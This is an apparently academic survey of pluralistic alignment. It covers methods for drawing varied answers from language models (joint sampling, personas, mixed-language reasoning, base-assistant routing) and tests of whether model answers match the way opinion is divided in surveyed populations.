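Suppose two arguments for taking the job abroad have a similarity of 0.9, while an argument for going and one for staying have a similarity of 0.2. The weights are 0.19 and 0.96, so the pair with both stances is about five times as likely to be sampled. But if similarity were based on shared vocabulary, the process would tend to avoid pairs such as "She should take the job" and "She should not take the job", which cover both stances in nearly the same words. So similarity has to be defined in advance. Zhang and colleagues' prompt leaves this to the model, which is convenient, but nobody can inspect the definition the model uses.

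GPT-4o's replies to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" show the effect in an ordinary conversation. When the model wrote four replies separately, all of them began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four together, one suggested talking through the unfinished task, another warned that chatting might be another way to put it off, and a third said that life is not all about productivity. These replies express different views about work and rest, which do not fit neatly on either of the two scales the study measured. This suggests that asking for several replies together can bring out differences in other values too.

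Like any list, a set written this way can cover a view without showing how many people hold it.

### Why the candidates limit what training can learn

This weakness matters less when raters choose among the replies, because their choices can supply the proportions. Suppose 92% of an assistant's replies argue for taking the job abroad and 8% for staying, while 60% of raters favour going and 40% favour staying. Four independent draws include both stances only 28% of the time. Nearly all the other sets contain four arguments for going, so raters who favour staying have to pick one of those. If raters choose their own stance whenever it is available, only about 11% of the recorded choices favour staying (40% of 28%), compared with 40% when every set contains both stances.

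The damage depends on how training uses these choices. A model that imitates the chosen replies moves towards the 11%. A reward model can in principle recover the 60/40 division from the sets with both stances, but the other 72% of sets give it no information about this division, because differences in wording decide those choices. If the chance per draw were only 4%, about 85% of sets would be uninformative about the stance.

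Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on training with PRISM, a set of conversations about values and contested topics from some 1,500 people. They used only the opening prompts, 5,463 for training and 608 for testing. For each prompt there were three sets of four candidates:

- separate draws from Llama 3.3 70B at a temperature of 1;
- the original PRISM replies, drawn separately from 21 models (an older group than the 21 in the comparison with people);
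- four replies that Llama 3.3 70B wrote together when asked for diverse values.

GPT-4o then chose the reply from each set that best expressed a given value, as if every rater wanted, for example, traditional replies. The researchers used these choices to adapt two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. One method added ten example prompts and their chosen replies to the model's instructions, without any training. The other three were fine-tuning on the chosen replies, fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), and fine-tuning followed by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, with rewards from the judge. The judge then compared replies from the adapted and original models. A win rate of 50% means the adapted model expressed the value no more than the original did.

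The table shows the win rates of the smaller model after fine-tuning and DPO, in per cent.

| Value | Separate draws, one model | Separate draws, 21 models | Written together, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8 | 52.7 | 70.1 |
| Traditional | 48.9 | 56.3 | 81.2 |
| Self-expression | 67.6 | 63.2 | 95.8 |
| Survival | 50.9 | 61.6 | 80.8 |

With separate draws, all the fine-tuned models had win rates between 43% and 68%, most within ten points of chance. Drawing from 21 models helped somewhat with traditional and survival values, but much less than having one model write the four replies together. Zhang and colleagues report win rates of around 70% to 90% for that approach, which matches the results for three of the four values. For secular-rational values, most win rates were between 55% and 70%, probably because the original models already leaned that way and left less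 room for improvement.

Candidates written together had the highest win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model, although the researchers report an improvement for every method and value. The exception was the smaller model with ten examples of survival replies in its instructions, which had a win rate of 42.8% with candidates written together and 49.4% with candidates from the 21 models.

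The GRPO results are harder to compare because the settings were unequal. The KL penalty weight β was often higher for models trained on separate draws, which held them closer to their starting point. For survival values with the larger model, β was 0.4 with separate draws and 0.05 with replies written together. The researchers raised β because some models otherwise collapsed into refusing requests or answering "no" to almost everything. Part of the gap in win rates may come from the penalty, but not all of it, since the gap remains where β was equal. For traditional values with the smaller model, β was 0.1 for both kinds of candidate from a single model, and the win rates were 51% with separate draws and 83% with replies written together.

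GPT-4o both labeled the candidates and judged the results, so the test's negative result is more convincing than its positive one. Even with the same preference guiding both labeling and grading, the model learned little from candidates that were all alike. Real raters, who disagree and change their minds, would hardly do better. The positive result might partly reflect features that GPT-4o favors but that don't change the substance of a reply. In 120 comparisons that the researchers labeled by hand, GPT-4o's judgments were right about 86% of the time on the first scale and 78% on the second.

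One example output suggests that such a feature might be a stated outlook, which could win a comparison even if the advice stays the same. Asked whether organic food is healthier than genetically modified food, a model steered towards secular-rational values with replies written together described itself as "a critical thinker", then presented both sides and left the decision to the reader's own values. The model steered with separate draws also presented both sides and ended with balanced advice.

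Each adapted model also learned a single value. The experiment showed that varied candidates let a model learn a preference it rarely expressed by default. It did not test whether a model could learn from a divided population and then give answers in the same proportions as that population.

### The Community Alignment dataset

Because of these results, Zhang and colleagues collected and publicly released Community Alignment, a dataset of human choices. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. PRISM has 27,172 comparisons, almost all in English. A 2025 version of the study by Zhang and colleagues reported almost 200,000 comparisons in Community Alignment, before a second round of collection that aimed to recruit more people from underrepresented groups.

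In every conversation, annotators chose among four replies from Llama 3.3 70B. For the first prompt, three of the replies came from one request for diverse values and the fourth was the model's default. For later prompts, all four came from one request. The wording had changed since the experiments to make the model avoid openings such as "As a X" or "From Y perspective", which would have revealed the value a reply was meant to express. Annotators gave reasons for 44% of their choices.

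The dataset can also show how opinion divides on a single prompt, because at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Ten choices give only a rough estimate, since the standard error for a true 60/40 split is about 15 percentage points, and a sample split of 50/50 or 80/20 would not be surprising. People also chose among only four replies from one model, so a view that Llama did not produce would be missing here too.

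Who took part, and what they discussed, limits what the data can represent. The researchers had planned to match the annotators to each country's chatbot users by age, gender, ethnicity and education, but failed. Of the Indian annotators, 69% were men. People over 55 had trouble with the annotation software and often needed help by video call. All annotators had to know some English, and 77% of the Americans had at least a post-secondary degree. The researchers therefore also identified subsets, totaling 2,215 people, that are balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance education.

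The instructions for generating the prepared prompts excluded politics, health, hate speech and human rights, among other subjects, so some of the sharpest disagreements over values are missing from the prompts that many people answered. Annotators could write their own prompts about religion, family or politics, but fewer people answered the same one.

Zhang and colleagues expect the best evidence for their sampling method to come from others who build on the dataset. Two later projects have used only its English part, leaving out the languages that most distinguish it from earlier collections. *MixDPO* (2026) trains models to account for how strongly people hold a preference. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) studies how preferences differ between people, using data from 200 annotators with a median of 225 preference pairs each.

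### Other languages and newer models

The tilt towards secular-rational and self-expression values was strongest in English. It was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. The 41% figure therefore applies only to English replies, and a user who writes in another language may see a different range of values.

The 21 models also date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have directly repeated the survey and the coverage test on 2026 models. The nearest check is *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), which tested GPT-5.4 and recent Claude and Gemini models on ten personal dilemmas. It compared 840 replies, for ten countries and in seven languages, with answers to the World Values Survey. All three models were more individualist than the survey answers, by an average of 0.76 points on the study's scale.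 The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, and was 0.82 for India. For Japan, the models were 0.43 points less individualist than contemporary Japanese answers, because they reproduced a traditional stereotype.

This points in the same direction as the 2025 results but measures something different, because it compares a model's replies with a country's average. A model could match every country perfectly and still give all Indians the same reply. The comparison does not show whether four draws would include the view of an Indian who disagrees with the national average.

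Other tests give little reason to expect newer models to vary more by default. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the range of ideas that people and models produce. In its test of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the model's default output was the least diverse on every overall measure, though the study concerns ideas, not values. Letting models reason before they answer does not seem to change much either. In *GYROval*, models made the same choice with and without reasoning 90% to 97% of the time. It would be fairly easy to test whether a request for diverse values still raises coverage as much on current models, since the 60 prompts, the curated replies and the judge's instructions are all public.

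## Varying the persona, the language or the model

A list or a random string changes how a model chooses among answers to one fixed request. A program can also change the request from one call to the next. It can tell the model to answer as a teacher and then as a nurse, or have it reason in Hebrew and then in French, or send the question to a different model. If a share $w_c$ of the calls uses condition $c$, the pooled answers follow the mixture

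$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c w_c \, p(y \mid x, c)$$

Each stance's share in the pool is therefore a weighted average of its shares under the separate conditions. Suppose an assistant recommends the job abroad in 92% of its answers, and half of the calls use conditions that leave this unchanged. For the pool to match the population's 60/40 split, the other half would have to recommend staying 72% of the time. Coverage is much easier to achieve. If one condition in ten reliably made the model argue for staying, a set of ten answers, one from each condition, would always include that view. Both goals require at least one condition that gets the model to argue for the side it usually leaves out.

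### How much of a person to describe

Persona prompting puts a description of a person before the question and tells the model to answer as that person. In *More Is Not More*, Qiyang Yao tested how detailed the description should be. Seven chat models answered 100 open questions from real chatbot conversations as the same 20 people, at four levels of detail:

- an occupation, in one sentence;
- the occupation plus name, age, race, gender and location;
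- education, income, marital status, religion and political leaning as well, about 60 words in all;
- a life story of about 150 words on top of that profile.

Another model extracted the individual opinions from every answer, and Yao measured the average distance in meaning between them. The one-sentence occupation increased this distance on all seven models, and on six of them it added more than all the later details combined. Adding name, age, race, gender and location reduced the distance on three models. The next level of detail changed it by only 0.004 on average, compared with 0.03 to 0.08 for the occupation, and the life story increased it slightly. Yao tentatively suggests that an occupation calls up a wide range of text, while several demographic attributes together push the model towards a stereotype.

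Simpler changes had much smaller effects. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 added at most 0.004, and an instruction to consider diverse perspectives added at most 0.015. The weak effect of the instruction is compatible with the large gains from asking for diverse values in the five-country study, where the model wrote four replies together in one call. In Yao's test, each call received the same instruction separately, so nothing made one answer differ from the next.

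Distances in meaning can also grow because answers use different examples, so Yao had people check one of the comparisons. Twenty-seven annotators compared 42 pairs of answers, one written with only an occupation and the other with basic demographics added, without knowing which was which. They found a broader range of viewpoints in the occupation-only answer 38% of the time and in the other answer 29% of the time, and saw no difference in most of the remaining cases. The difference is not statistically significant, and the two ratings each pair received agreed only 52% of the time. The annotators also rated the breadth of single answers, whereas personas are meant to make separate answers differ from one another. The ratings give no reason to add the demographics, but they are only weak evidence that adding them does harm.

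Neither measure counts stances, and personas can bring different details to a question while taking the same stance. When asked why some men are uncomfortable with assertive women, one persona talked about girls who speak up in class and get called bossy. When asked about the job abroad, a nurse might discuss the father's medication and a pilot might discuss the flights home, but both might recommend going.

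Adding more personas seems to increase the diversity of opinions more than making each persona longer. Yao divided the 20 people with life stories into random groups of five and compared the groups' opinions. Between 59% and 82% of the kinds of opinion in one group had no close match in another. When the answers written without personas were split in half, the figure was about 30%. Part of this difference is probably due to the groups being smaller than the halves, since small samples overlap less by chance.

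Life stories helped much less when the personas talked to each other. The stories increased the number of distinct kinds of opinion by 82% when each persona answered alone over three rounds, but by only 15% in a group discussion, because the personas tended to converge on a shared account. Still, the discussions and the solo rounds produced largely different opinions, so Yao recommends running both and merging the results.

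### What a label predicts about a person

How well a persona can stand for a person depends partly on how much its description predicts about a real person's judgments. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, began by measuring this without a language model. They used ten datasets in which people had judged texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony, or had judged whether some behaviour was socially acceptable. They used regression to separate the variation that came from the texts from the variation that the raters' characteristics could predict. Those characteristics explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the total variation. In the seven datasets that recorded only basic demographics, such as age and gender, the highest figure was 9.7%.

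The regression ignored combinations of characteristics, so a better model might predict somewhat more. Characteristics also predict the answers to some questions much better. They explained 72% of the variation in votes in the 2012 US presidential election, although they included attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics.

In the running example, figures as low as these mean that a model can lose the minority view entirely if it gives each persona its group's majority view. Suppose 60% of a population favours going, and a demographic label that divides the population into equal halves explains 3% of the variation in stance. About 68% of one half and 52% of the other then favour going, so the model would recommend going every time. If the label explained 10%, the shares would be about 75% and 45%, and the same model would produce a 50/50 split. A faithful simulation has to preserve the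 disagreement within each group, which the label does not explain.

Hu and Collier then tested whether adding a rater's characteristics to the prompt helped language models predict that person's ratings. Across four of the datasets, the improvements were modest and depended on the model. For one set of toxicity ratings, the share of variation explained by Llama-2-70b's predictions rose from 17% to 40%, while GPT-4's fell from 56% to 53%. Adding these characteristics helped most on texts where many raters disagreed by small amounts. A persona can evidently make a model rate a comment as slightly more offensive, but changing the model's answer from "go" to "stay" is a larger shift.

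### Reasoning in another language

If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, a developer can also vary the language of that reasoning. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) did this while keeping every final answer in English. They began the reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking", translated into the chosen language, and the model usually continued in that language. A second fixed phrase at the start of the answer switched it back to English. In single-language sampling, the model reasons in the same language for every draw, while in mixed-language sampling it uses a different language for each.

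The experiments used 15 reasoning languages and models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, drawing 15 answers to each question at a temperature of 0.6. On NoveltyBench, 29% of Qwen3-8B's answers were distinct when it reasoned in English. The other 14 languages averaged 36%, with 41% for Hebrew, and mixing all 15 gave 44%. Across four models and two sets of questions, the mixture beat the best single language in five of eight cases. Mixing languages also means a developer doesn't have to find out which one is best. Ratings of answer quality fell by one to two points out of 100 when models reasoned in a language other than English.

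It is less clear why this works. Xu and Zhang averaged the models' internal activations during reasoning in each language and found that the further a language's average was from that of English, the more varied the answers were, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.88. They interpret this as sampling from regions of the model's "thinking space" that English does not reach. Another possibility is that post-training relies mostly on English text and so narrows the model's answers less in other languages. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and neither implies that a model reasoning in Hebrew expresses the values of Hebrew speakers.

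Xu and Zhang also tested cultural values, using multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey. They scored the 15 answers to each question by entropy, on a scale from 0 (all answers identical) to 100 (answers spread evenly over the options). The table compares their method with four alternatives. In multilingual prompting, the question itself appears in each of the 15 languages.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-8B |
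|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reasoning | 40.0 | 31.6 | 40.1 | 52.3 |
| Temperature raised to 1 | 39.0 | 32.7 | 43.6 | 60.1 |
| Request for novel answers | 52.7 | 38.0 | 53.4 | 54.7 |
| Multilingual prompting | 52.0 | 45.1 | 46.1 | 67.2 |
| Mixed-language reasoning | 59.0 | 48.4 | 50.4 | 73.3 |

Mixed-language reasoning scored highest on three of the four models. On Qwen3-32B, a plain request for novel answers scored higher, although the paper describes its method as consistently the best. On a second benchmark, about everyday knowledge in different cultures, mixed-language reasoning scored highest on all four models, but by smaller margins.

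In the running example, a question with two options, a 92/8 split has an entropy of about 40, the score of Qwen3-8B with English reasoning. A score of 59 corresponds to a split of about 86/14. This change improves coverage, raising the chance that ten answers include the minority stance from 57% to about 78%, but the split is still far from 60/40, which scores 97.

Entropy also doesn't depend on which answer is more common. A model that recommended staying 60% of the time would also score 97. Xu and Zhang acknowledge that entropy is only a proxy for cultural pluralism. They did not compare the models' answers with survey responses from any country, so the test shows that the answers spread over more options, but not that they moved closer to anyone's opinions.

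### Pooling models that agree

Using several models adds to the range of views only if the models differ. If ten models each recommend going 92% of the time and staying 8% of the time, a set of one answer from each model includes a recommendation to stay 57% of the time, as often as a set of ten answers from just one of them. If nine models always recommended going and the tenth recommended staying 80% of the time, the pooled answers would also split 92/8, but 80% of the sets of one answer from each model would contain both recommendations.

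Current models seem closer to the first case. *More Is Not More* cites *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 paper by Liwei Jiang and others, as evidence that different models converge on similar viewpoints. The five-country study also suggests this, because candidates that one model wrote together were better for training than separate draws from 21 models.

A developer can also choose or train models so that they disagree. *Modular Pluralism* (Shangbin Feng and others, 2024) was an early attempt to achieve pluralism by having several language models collaborate. If one model represented people who favour going and another represented people who favour staying, a program could take 60 of every 100 answers from the first and 40 from the second. This would give exact proportions, but the developer would have to know the population's split and have a model that represents each side well.

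### Switching between a model and its own ancestor

A base model reliably differs from the assistant that developers made from it. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a preliminary test that drew ten answers per prompt from both versions of Llama-3-8B. On average, the base model gave 8.1 distinct answers and the assistant gave 2.6, but a reward model rated the base model's answers at only 1.3 and the assistant's at 7.6.

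Taking half of the answers from each would average these properties. With a 60/40 base model and a 92/8 assistant, the pool would split 76/24, and half of its answers would have the base model's quality. Wang and colleagues instead let the two models write each answer together. Before each word, a small program called a router decides which model supplies it:

$$p(y_t) = w_t \, p_{\text{base}}(y_t) + (1 - w_t)\, p_{\text{assistant}}(y_t), \qquad w_t \in \{0, 1\}$$

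One of their routing rules uses the base model whenever its most likely token has a probability below a threshold γ (unrelated to the typicality exponent of the same name). A low maximum probability suggests that several continuations are plausible, so there is room for variety. Other rules use the assistant for punctuation or function words such as "and" and "if", because the two models' predictions for such tokens often differ for stylistic reasons. Combining both kinds of rule worked best.

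In the running example, the base model begins with "Go" at probability 0.45, "She" at 0.30 and "Stay" at 0.25. With γ = 0.6, the router takes this word from the base model, since 0.45 is below the threshold. If the word is "She", the assistant supplies the predictable "should", and the base model then supplies "go" or "stay", each with probability 0.5. The base model supplies every word that determines the stance, so the 60/40 split is preserved even though the assistant writes most of the text. With γ = 0.4, the assistant would supply all of these words, and the stances would follow its own split.

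The method can also lose small minorities. If the base model began with "Go" at 0.9 and "Stay" at 0.1, it would count as confident, and the router would leave the choice to the assistant. Keeping that minority would require a threshold above 0.9, and the base model would then write much more of the text.

Wang and colleagues report a 21.3% joint improvement in diversity and quality over the strongest competing methods that need no training, which included diverse beam search and repeated requests in one conversation. They tested instructions, dialogue and creative writing on two pairs of models with seven or eight billion parameters, but did not count the stances in the outputs. The method needs access to the base model, and for values it can at best recover that model's proportions. The assistant also has to continue sensibly after "Stay", a word it would rarely have chosen itself, and if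 it has lost the ability to argue for staying, it might return to recommending the job.

### When a model can no longer take the other side

Most of these methods therefore depend on steerability, which steerable pluralism requires. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training can destroy it. They used CDEval, a collection of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite ends of a cultural value. One question, for instance, is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open, and others set personal goals against obligations to a group. For each of six values, they trained one copy of each model towards each end, making twelve copies per model, and tested the copies on questions not used in training.

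The study measured three things with multiple-choice questions. The first is the model's default, the answer it gives without instructions. For steerability, the model receives a description of one of two perspectives and has to answer from it. A question counts as steerable only if the model follows the instruction for both perspectives, so a model that always picks the same side scores zero. For recognition, the model only has to say which of the two answers expresses the described perspective.

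The table gives the averages for Llama-3.1 after fine-tuning on one side's answers, and after further training on recognition questions alone.

| | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default answer on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerable questions | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognised questions | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The initial 50% follows from training one copy of the model towards each end. After this training, the models chose the side they were trained towards on almost every question, even when told to take the other. The effect was just as strong for questions about work and family, which the training excluded.

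The low recognition score suggests that the models could no longer identify which answer the other perspective called for, and that they were mostly not refusing. Training them to match answers to perspectives restored steerability as well, even though the training included no instructions to adopt a perspective. It also left the default mostly in place, so a developer could give a model a firm default and still preserve its access to other views. Dierking and colleagues caution that the recovery does not prove that lost recognition caused the loss of steerability. The two kinds of prompt have similar wording, so part of the gain may be transfer between closely related tasks.

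Preference training had similar effects, and a weaker KL penalty made them worse. After DPO training on preference pairs, GPT-4.1 mini's steerability stayed above 80% with a KL penalty weight of 2 but fell below 25% with a weight of 0.05. The paper's β is the reciprocal of this weight, so its largest value, 1,000, corresponds to a weight of 0.001.

Disagreement among raters reduced the effect of training on the default only when the raters were almost evenly split. With reinforcement learning at a weight of 0.001, Llama-3.1 chose the trained side on 92% of questions when the simulated raters were unanimous, 93% when they split 75/25, and 70% when they split 55/45. The 60/40 population in the running example falls between the 75/25 and 55/45 splits.

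### Limits of the steerability experiment

The loss was much milder when the models answered in their own words. A judge model rated these answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 fully takes the requested side. When told to argue against their training, the Llama models scored 6.3 before that training and 5.1 after it. After training, they still leaned towards the requested side on average, although they almost never chose it in multiple-choice questions. Chatbot users usually read prose, so the fall from 88% to 0.9% in multiple-choice answers overstates what they would notice.

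Dierking and colleagues found a weaker effect in a smaller replication with real survey questions. They selected political questions from the Pew Research Center on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans give opposite answers. Steerability was only 46% before any training and fell to 31%. Recognition rose from 13% to 33%, so a loss of recognition cannot explain the fall in steerability here. Recognition training again improved both, raising recognition to 64% and steerability to 66%.

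The experiment also provides little evidence about chatbots in use, and the researchers say they did not design it for that purpose. They trained each model on a single value dimension, with one side always correct, whereas commercial post-training combines many goals, and its examples seldom all push the model in the same direction. GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial chat model, was highly steerable on these questions before this training, so its original post-training had not removed that ability. The researchers also ran each configuration only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

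Other work provides some evidence about released models. Dierking and colleagues cite a study by Taylor Sorensen and others, which found that instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models across a wide range of tasks. They also cite a 2025 paper by Sonia Murthy, Tomer Ullman and Jennifer Hu, whose title states that alignment reduces language models' conceptual diversity. Ordinary post-training may therefore cause a milder form of the same loss. The controlled experiment shows that one-sided training is enough to cause this loss, but not how much of it has occurred in any deployed model.

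### Steering with examples

A model may also be able to represent a group better than it does when given only a short description. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, by Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), makes a stronger case for personas, using prompts that name a group and include examples of its answers. Collecting such examples from people is expensive, so a base model infers them.

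The method starts with a set of questions and assigns the persona random answers. It then proposes changes to these answers and tends to keep those that make each answer easier to predict from all the others. Early in the search, it sometimes accepts a change that makes the answers harder to predict, which helps it avoid getting stuck on a poor set. Suppose a persona has answered that adult children should house their parents and that family comes before career. An answer in favour of leaving an ageing father would fit badly with these, so the search would probably change it. The questions and their final answers then go into a chat model's prompt as examples, before the new question.

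With Llama-3.1-70B, these inferred examples worked about as well as examples with human labels. For questions about the opinions of different countries, the chat model was right 71.7% of the time with inferred examples and 71.2% with human ones. The figures were 81.9% and 81.0% for American political groups, and 78.7% and 79.2% for preferences between styles of reply. A judge also rated how well open-ended answers to political questions represented a group, and the scores were 4.29 out of 5 with inferred examples and 4.44 with human ones. Both kinds of example worked clearly better than a description alone.

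Consistency between the examples mattered more than their individual accuracy. When Mahbub and colleagues made the inferred answers less consistent with each other but kept the same number correct, the model's accuracy fell by about eight points on both sets of survey questions. On the questions about countries, the inconsistent examples were no better than no examples. This could also help explain why adding demographic details increases opinion diversity so little, since a list of attributes does not show the model how a person's opinions fit together.

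The results are good evidence that a chat model can express more perspectives than a short description brings out. They are weaker evidence that it can express them in the right proportions, because the correct answer in the survey tests was the most common one in each group. If 60% of a country favoured taking the job abroad, a model could score perfectly by recommending it every time. Examples chosen for consistency may make the proportions less accurate, since they describe a person whose views are unusually consistent. The American results are compatible with this concern, since examples helped with Democrats and Republicans but not significantly with Independents, who by definition share no party line.

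The inferred examples improved accuracy considerably for Turkey and Jordan, made no significant difference for Nigeria and Russia, and reduced accuracy for Brazil. A small model, OLMo-3-7B, did worse with these examples than with none on three of the four tests. For groups that are rare in the training text, Mahbub and colleagues suggest asking real people the questions on which the inferred answers fit together worst. People's answers to these questions improved accuracy on new questions substantially more than the same number of answers to arbitrary questions.

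## Matching the proportions of opinion in a population

A chat model that can argue for both stances may still express them in the wrong proportions. Distributional pluralism requires its answers to divide as the population does, so a developer has to compare the split in its answers with survey results. The comparison depends heavily on how the developer measures the split. For example, a model that almost always recommends the job abroad may still estimate public opinion fairly accurately when asked.

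### Three ways to read an opinion distribution

Suppose a developer turns the running example into a survey question with two options, "A" for going and "B" for staying. There are three common ways to get a distribution over the options from a model:

- **Token probabilities.** The developer reads off the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token.
- **Repeated answers.** The developer asks the question many times, often with a different persona each time, and counts the answers.
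- **A written distribution.** The developer asks what percentage of people would choose each option, and the model writes the percentages.

Token probabilities and repeated answers both measure the model's behaviour. For a one-letter answer to a fixed prompt at temperature 1, they agree apart from sampling error, because the program draws the answers from those probabilities. A written distribution measures what the model can state about people. (Verbalized sampling uses the same format but asks for possible replies instead of an estimate of public opinion.) *Speak vs. Know* (2026) found that the written distribution matches the shape of human opinion, while the token probabilities reflect what the model would answer. A model can therefore describe a divided population fairly well and still give nearly every user the same answer.

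The three methods also require different amounts of computation. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared them on a question with about 300 possible answers, the destinations of flights from one airport. Llama 3.3 70B named only two destinations in 300 separate calls, but listed 35 when asked once to write out a distribution. Using token probabilities would have required 300 to 900 computations, because an airport code can consist of several tokens, and most providers reveal only the few most probable tokens at each step. The longer list may not be accurate, but a developer can compare it with real passenger numbers.

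### Total variation distance and the even guess

The usual measure of the gap between a model's distribution $q$ and a population's distribution $p$ is the total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change to make the two distributions equal, so 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. If a population splits 60/40 between two options and a model's answers split 92/8, both options are off by 0.32, and the distance is ½ × (0.32 + 0.32) = 0.32.

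A 50/50 guess, which requires no knowledge of anyone's opinions, is only 0.10 away. A method therefore has to do better than a 50/50 guess on the same questions before it can be said to match a population. The table shows why the questions have to be the same.

| Answers (go/stay) | Distance from 60/40 | Distance from 95/5 | Distance from 40/60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92/8 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| 100/0 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
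| 50/50 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

When nearly everyone agrees, a collapsed model scores very well and a guess that splits evenly across the answers scores very badly. A researcher can therefore make the same model look good or bad by choosing questions on which people mostly agree or mostly disagree.

Even a perfect sampler will show some error when the number of answers is limited. In thirty draws from a true 60/40 split, the sampled proportions differ from the true ones by about 0.07 on average, and the error is larger for questions with more options.

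### Describing opinion and sampling it

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) made the contrast between describing and sampling well known with *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. They tested how well GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and Anthropic's Haiku and Opus could reproduce the answers of groups such as Democrats or women to three sets of questions. For two sets, they selected opinion survey questions on which groups or countries disagree. For the third, 346 people rated how likely they were to read particular books.

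The researchers had each model write a sequence of 30 answers in one reply instead of making a separate call for each answer. The table gives the average distance from the human answers.

| Method | Total variation distance |
|---|---|
| Written distribution | 0.226 to 0.291 |
| Thirty answers in one reply | 0.278 to 0.328 |
| Even guess | 0.363 |
| Token probabilities | 0.455 to 0.550 |

All three models tested on their token probabilities did worse than an even guess, although their written estimates beat it. Meister and colleagues concluded that earlier studies, which mostly used token probabilities, had underestimated how well models can describe public opinion. The error of the sequences fell between those of the other two methods. Part of it comes from the sequences' length, since even 30 draws from the true distribution would be off by 0.115.

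To rule out missing information as the cause, the researchers told models the probability that a biased coin lands heads and asked for one flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were still far from the stated value, so giving a model a proportion is evidently not enough to make it answer in that proportion. The models came much closer when they wrote a sequence of 30 flips or stated the probability.

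The figures in the table are averages over two kinds of prompt. One kind only named the group, while the other also included the group's real answers to the five most similar survey questions, so some of the accuracy came from survey data in the prompt.

### Tests on newer models

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a more extreme version of the gap. As in Misaki and Akiba's tests, GPT-4o gave only the majority answer when told to follow a 70/30 split, this time in all 200 calls. When the researchers swapped the percentages, it gave only the other answer. Across five such tasks, the average error was at least 0.43 with each of eight prompts that asked for a single answer, compared with 0.03 when the model described the distribution in one call.

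They also tried having the model work through a sampling algorithm, but this hardly helped because the model could not produce the random number the algorithm needed. GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of calls asking for a random integer from 1 to 100. Misaki and Akiba's random strings do not depend on a single random number, which may explain why they improved the same model's results so much.

Jang and colleagues tested real opinions with 100 questions from the Pew Research Center and 100 personas, each with six demographic attributes. The personas' pooled answers were 0.46 away from the human results, while GPT-4o's written estimate was 0.22 away. The model gave the same answer all 50 times in 57% of the persona-question pairs that they repeated. The written estimate was still closer when the personas were matched to the people who had actually answered each question. For users who need a separate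 answer from each simulated person, Jang and colleagues suggest varying the wording and the order of the options between calls, which reduced the error by 21%, to about 0.36.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on 59 four-option Pew questions about the economy. For the sampled answers, a model replied in its own words and a judge model assigned the reply to an option. The researchers raised the temperature of the post-trained models to 1.5 to encourage variety. The table gives the average total variation distance for the US public and six groups within it.

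| Model | Written distribution | Sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.236 | 0.263 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.213 | 0.458 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.278 | 0.248 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.285 | 0.372 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.223 | 0.274 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, post-trained | 0.185 | 0.427 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.142 | not tested |
| Even guess | 0.271 | 0.271 |

Post-training made the sampled answers much worse than an even guess, but improved the written estimates of the two larger models. The base models' sampled answers were about as far from public opinion as the even guess on this measure, but did better on the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far misplaced answers have to move along a scale. This means the base models' errors tend to fall on neighbouring options, such as "agree" instead of "strongly agree".

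The base models also shrank differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. If 65% of one party and 55% of another favoured taking the job abroad, doubling would turn the 10-point gap into 20 points. A developer who combined such personas could get the national total right and still exaggerate the difference between the parties.

Grief-Albert and colleagues could not test whether this trade-off persists in the largest models, because companies do not release base versions of them. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models were more accurate when they wrote a distribution than when they were sampled, while models trained on data about human behaviour tended to do better when sampled. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second for sampled distributions and last for written ones. *Sample What You Say* (2026) reports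 that training a model to sample the proportions it states worked better than any temperature or prompt tested.

### What temperature does to simulated respondents

If the problem is too little variety, a higher temperature seems the natural remedy. The size of the collapse decides whether this can work. In some of the tasks that Jang and colleagues set, the logarithm of the odds between GPT-4o's two most likely answers exceeded 14, which means odds of more than a million to one. To turn odds of that size into a 70/30 split, the temperature would have to be

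$$T = \frac{14}{\ln(0.7/0.3)} \approx 17$$

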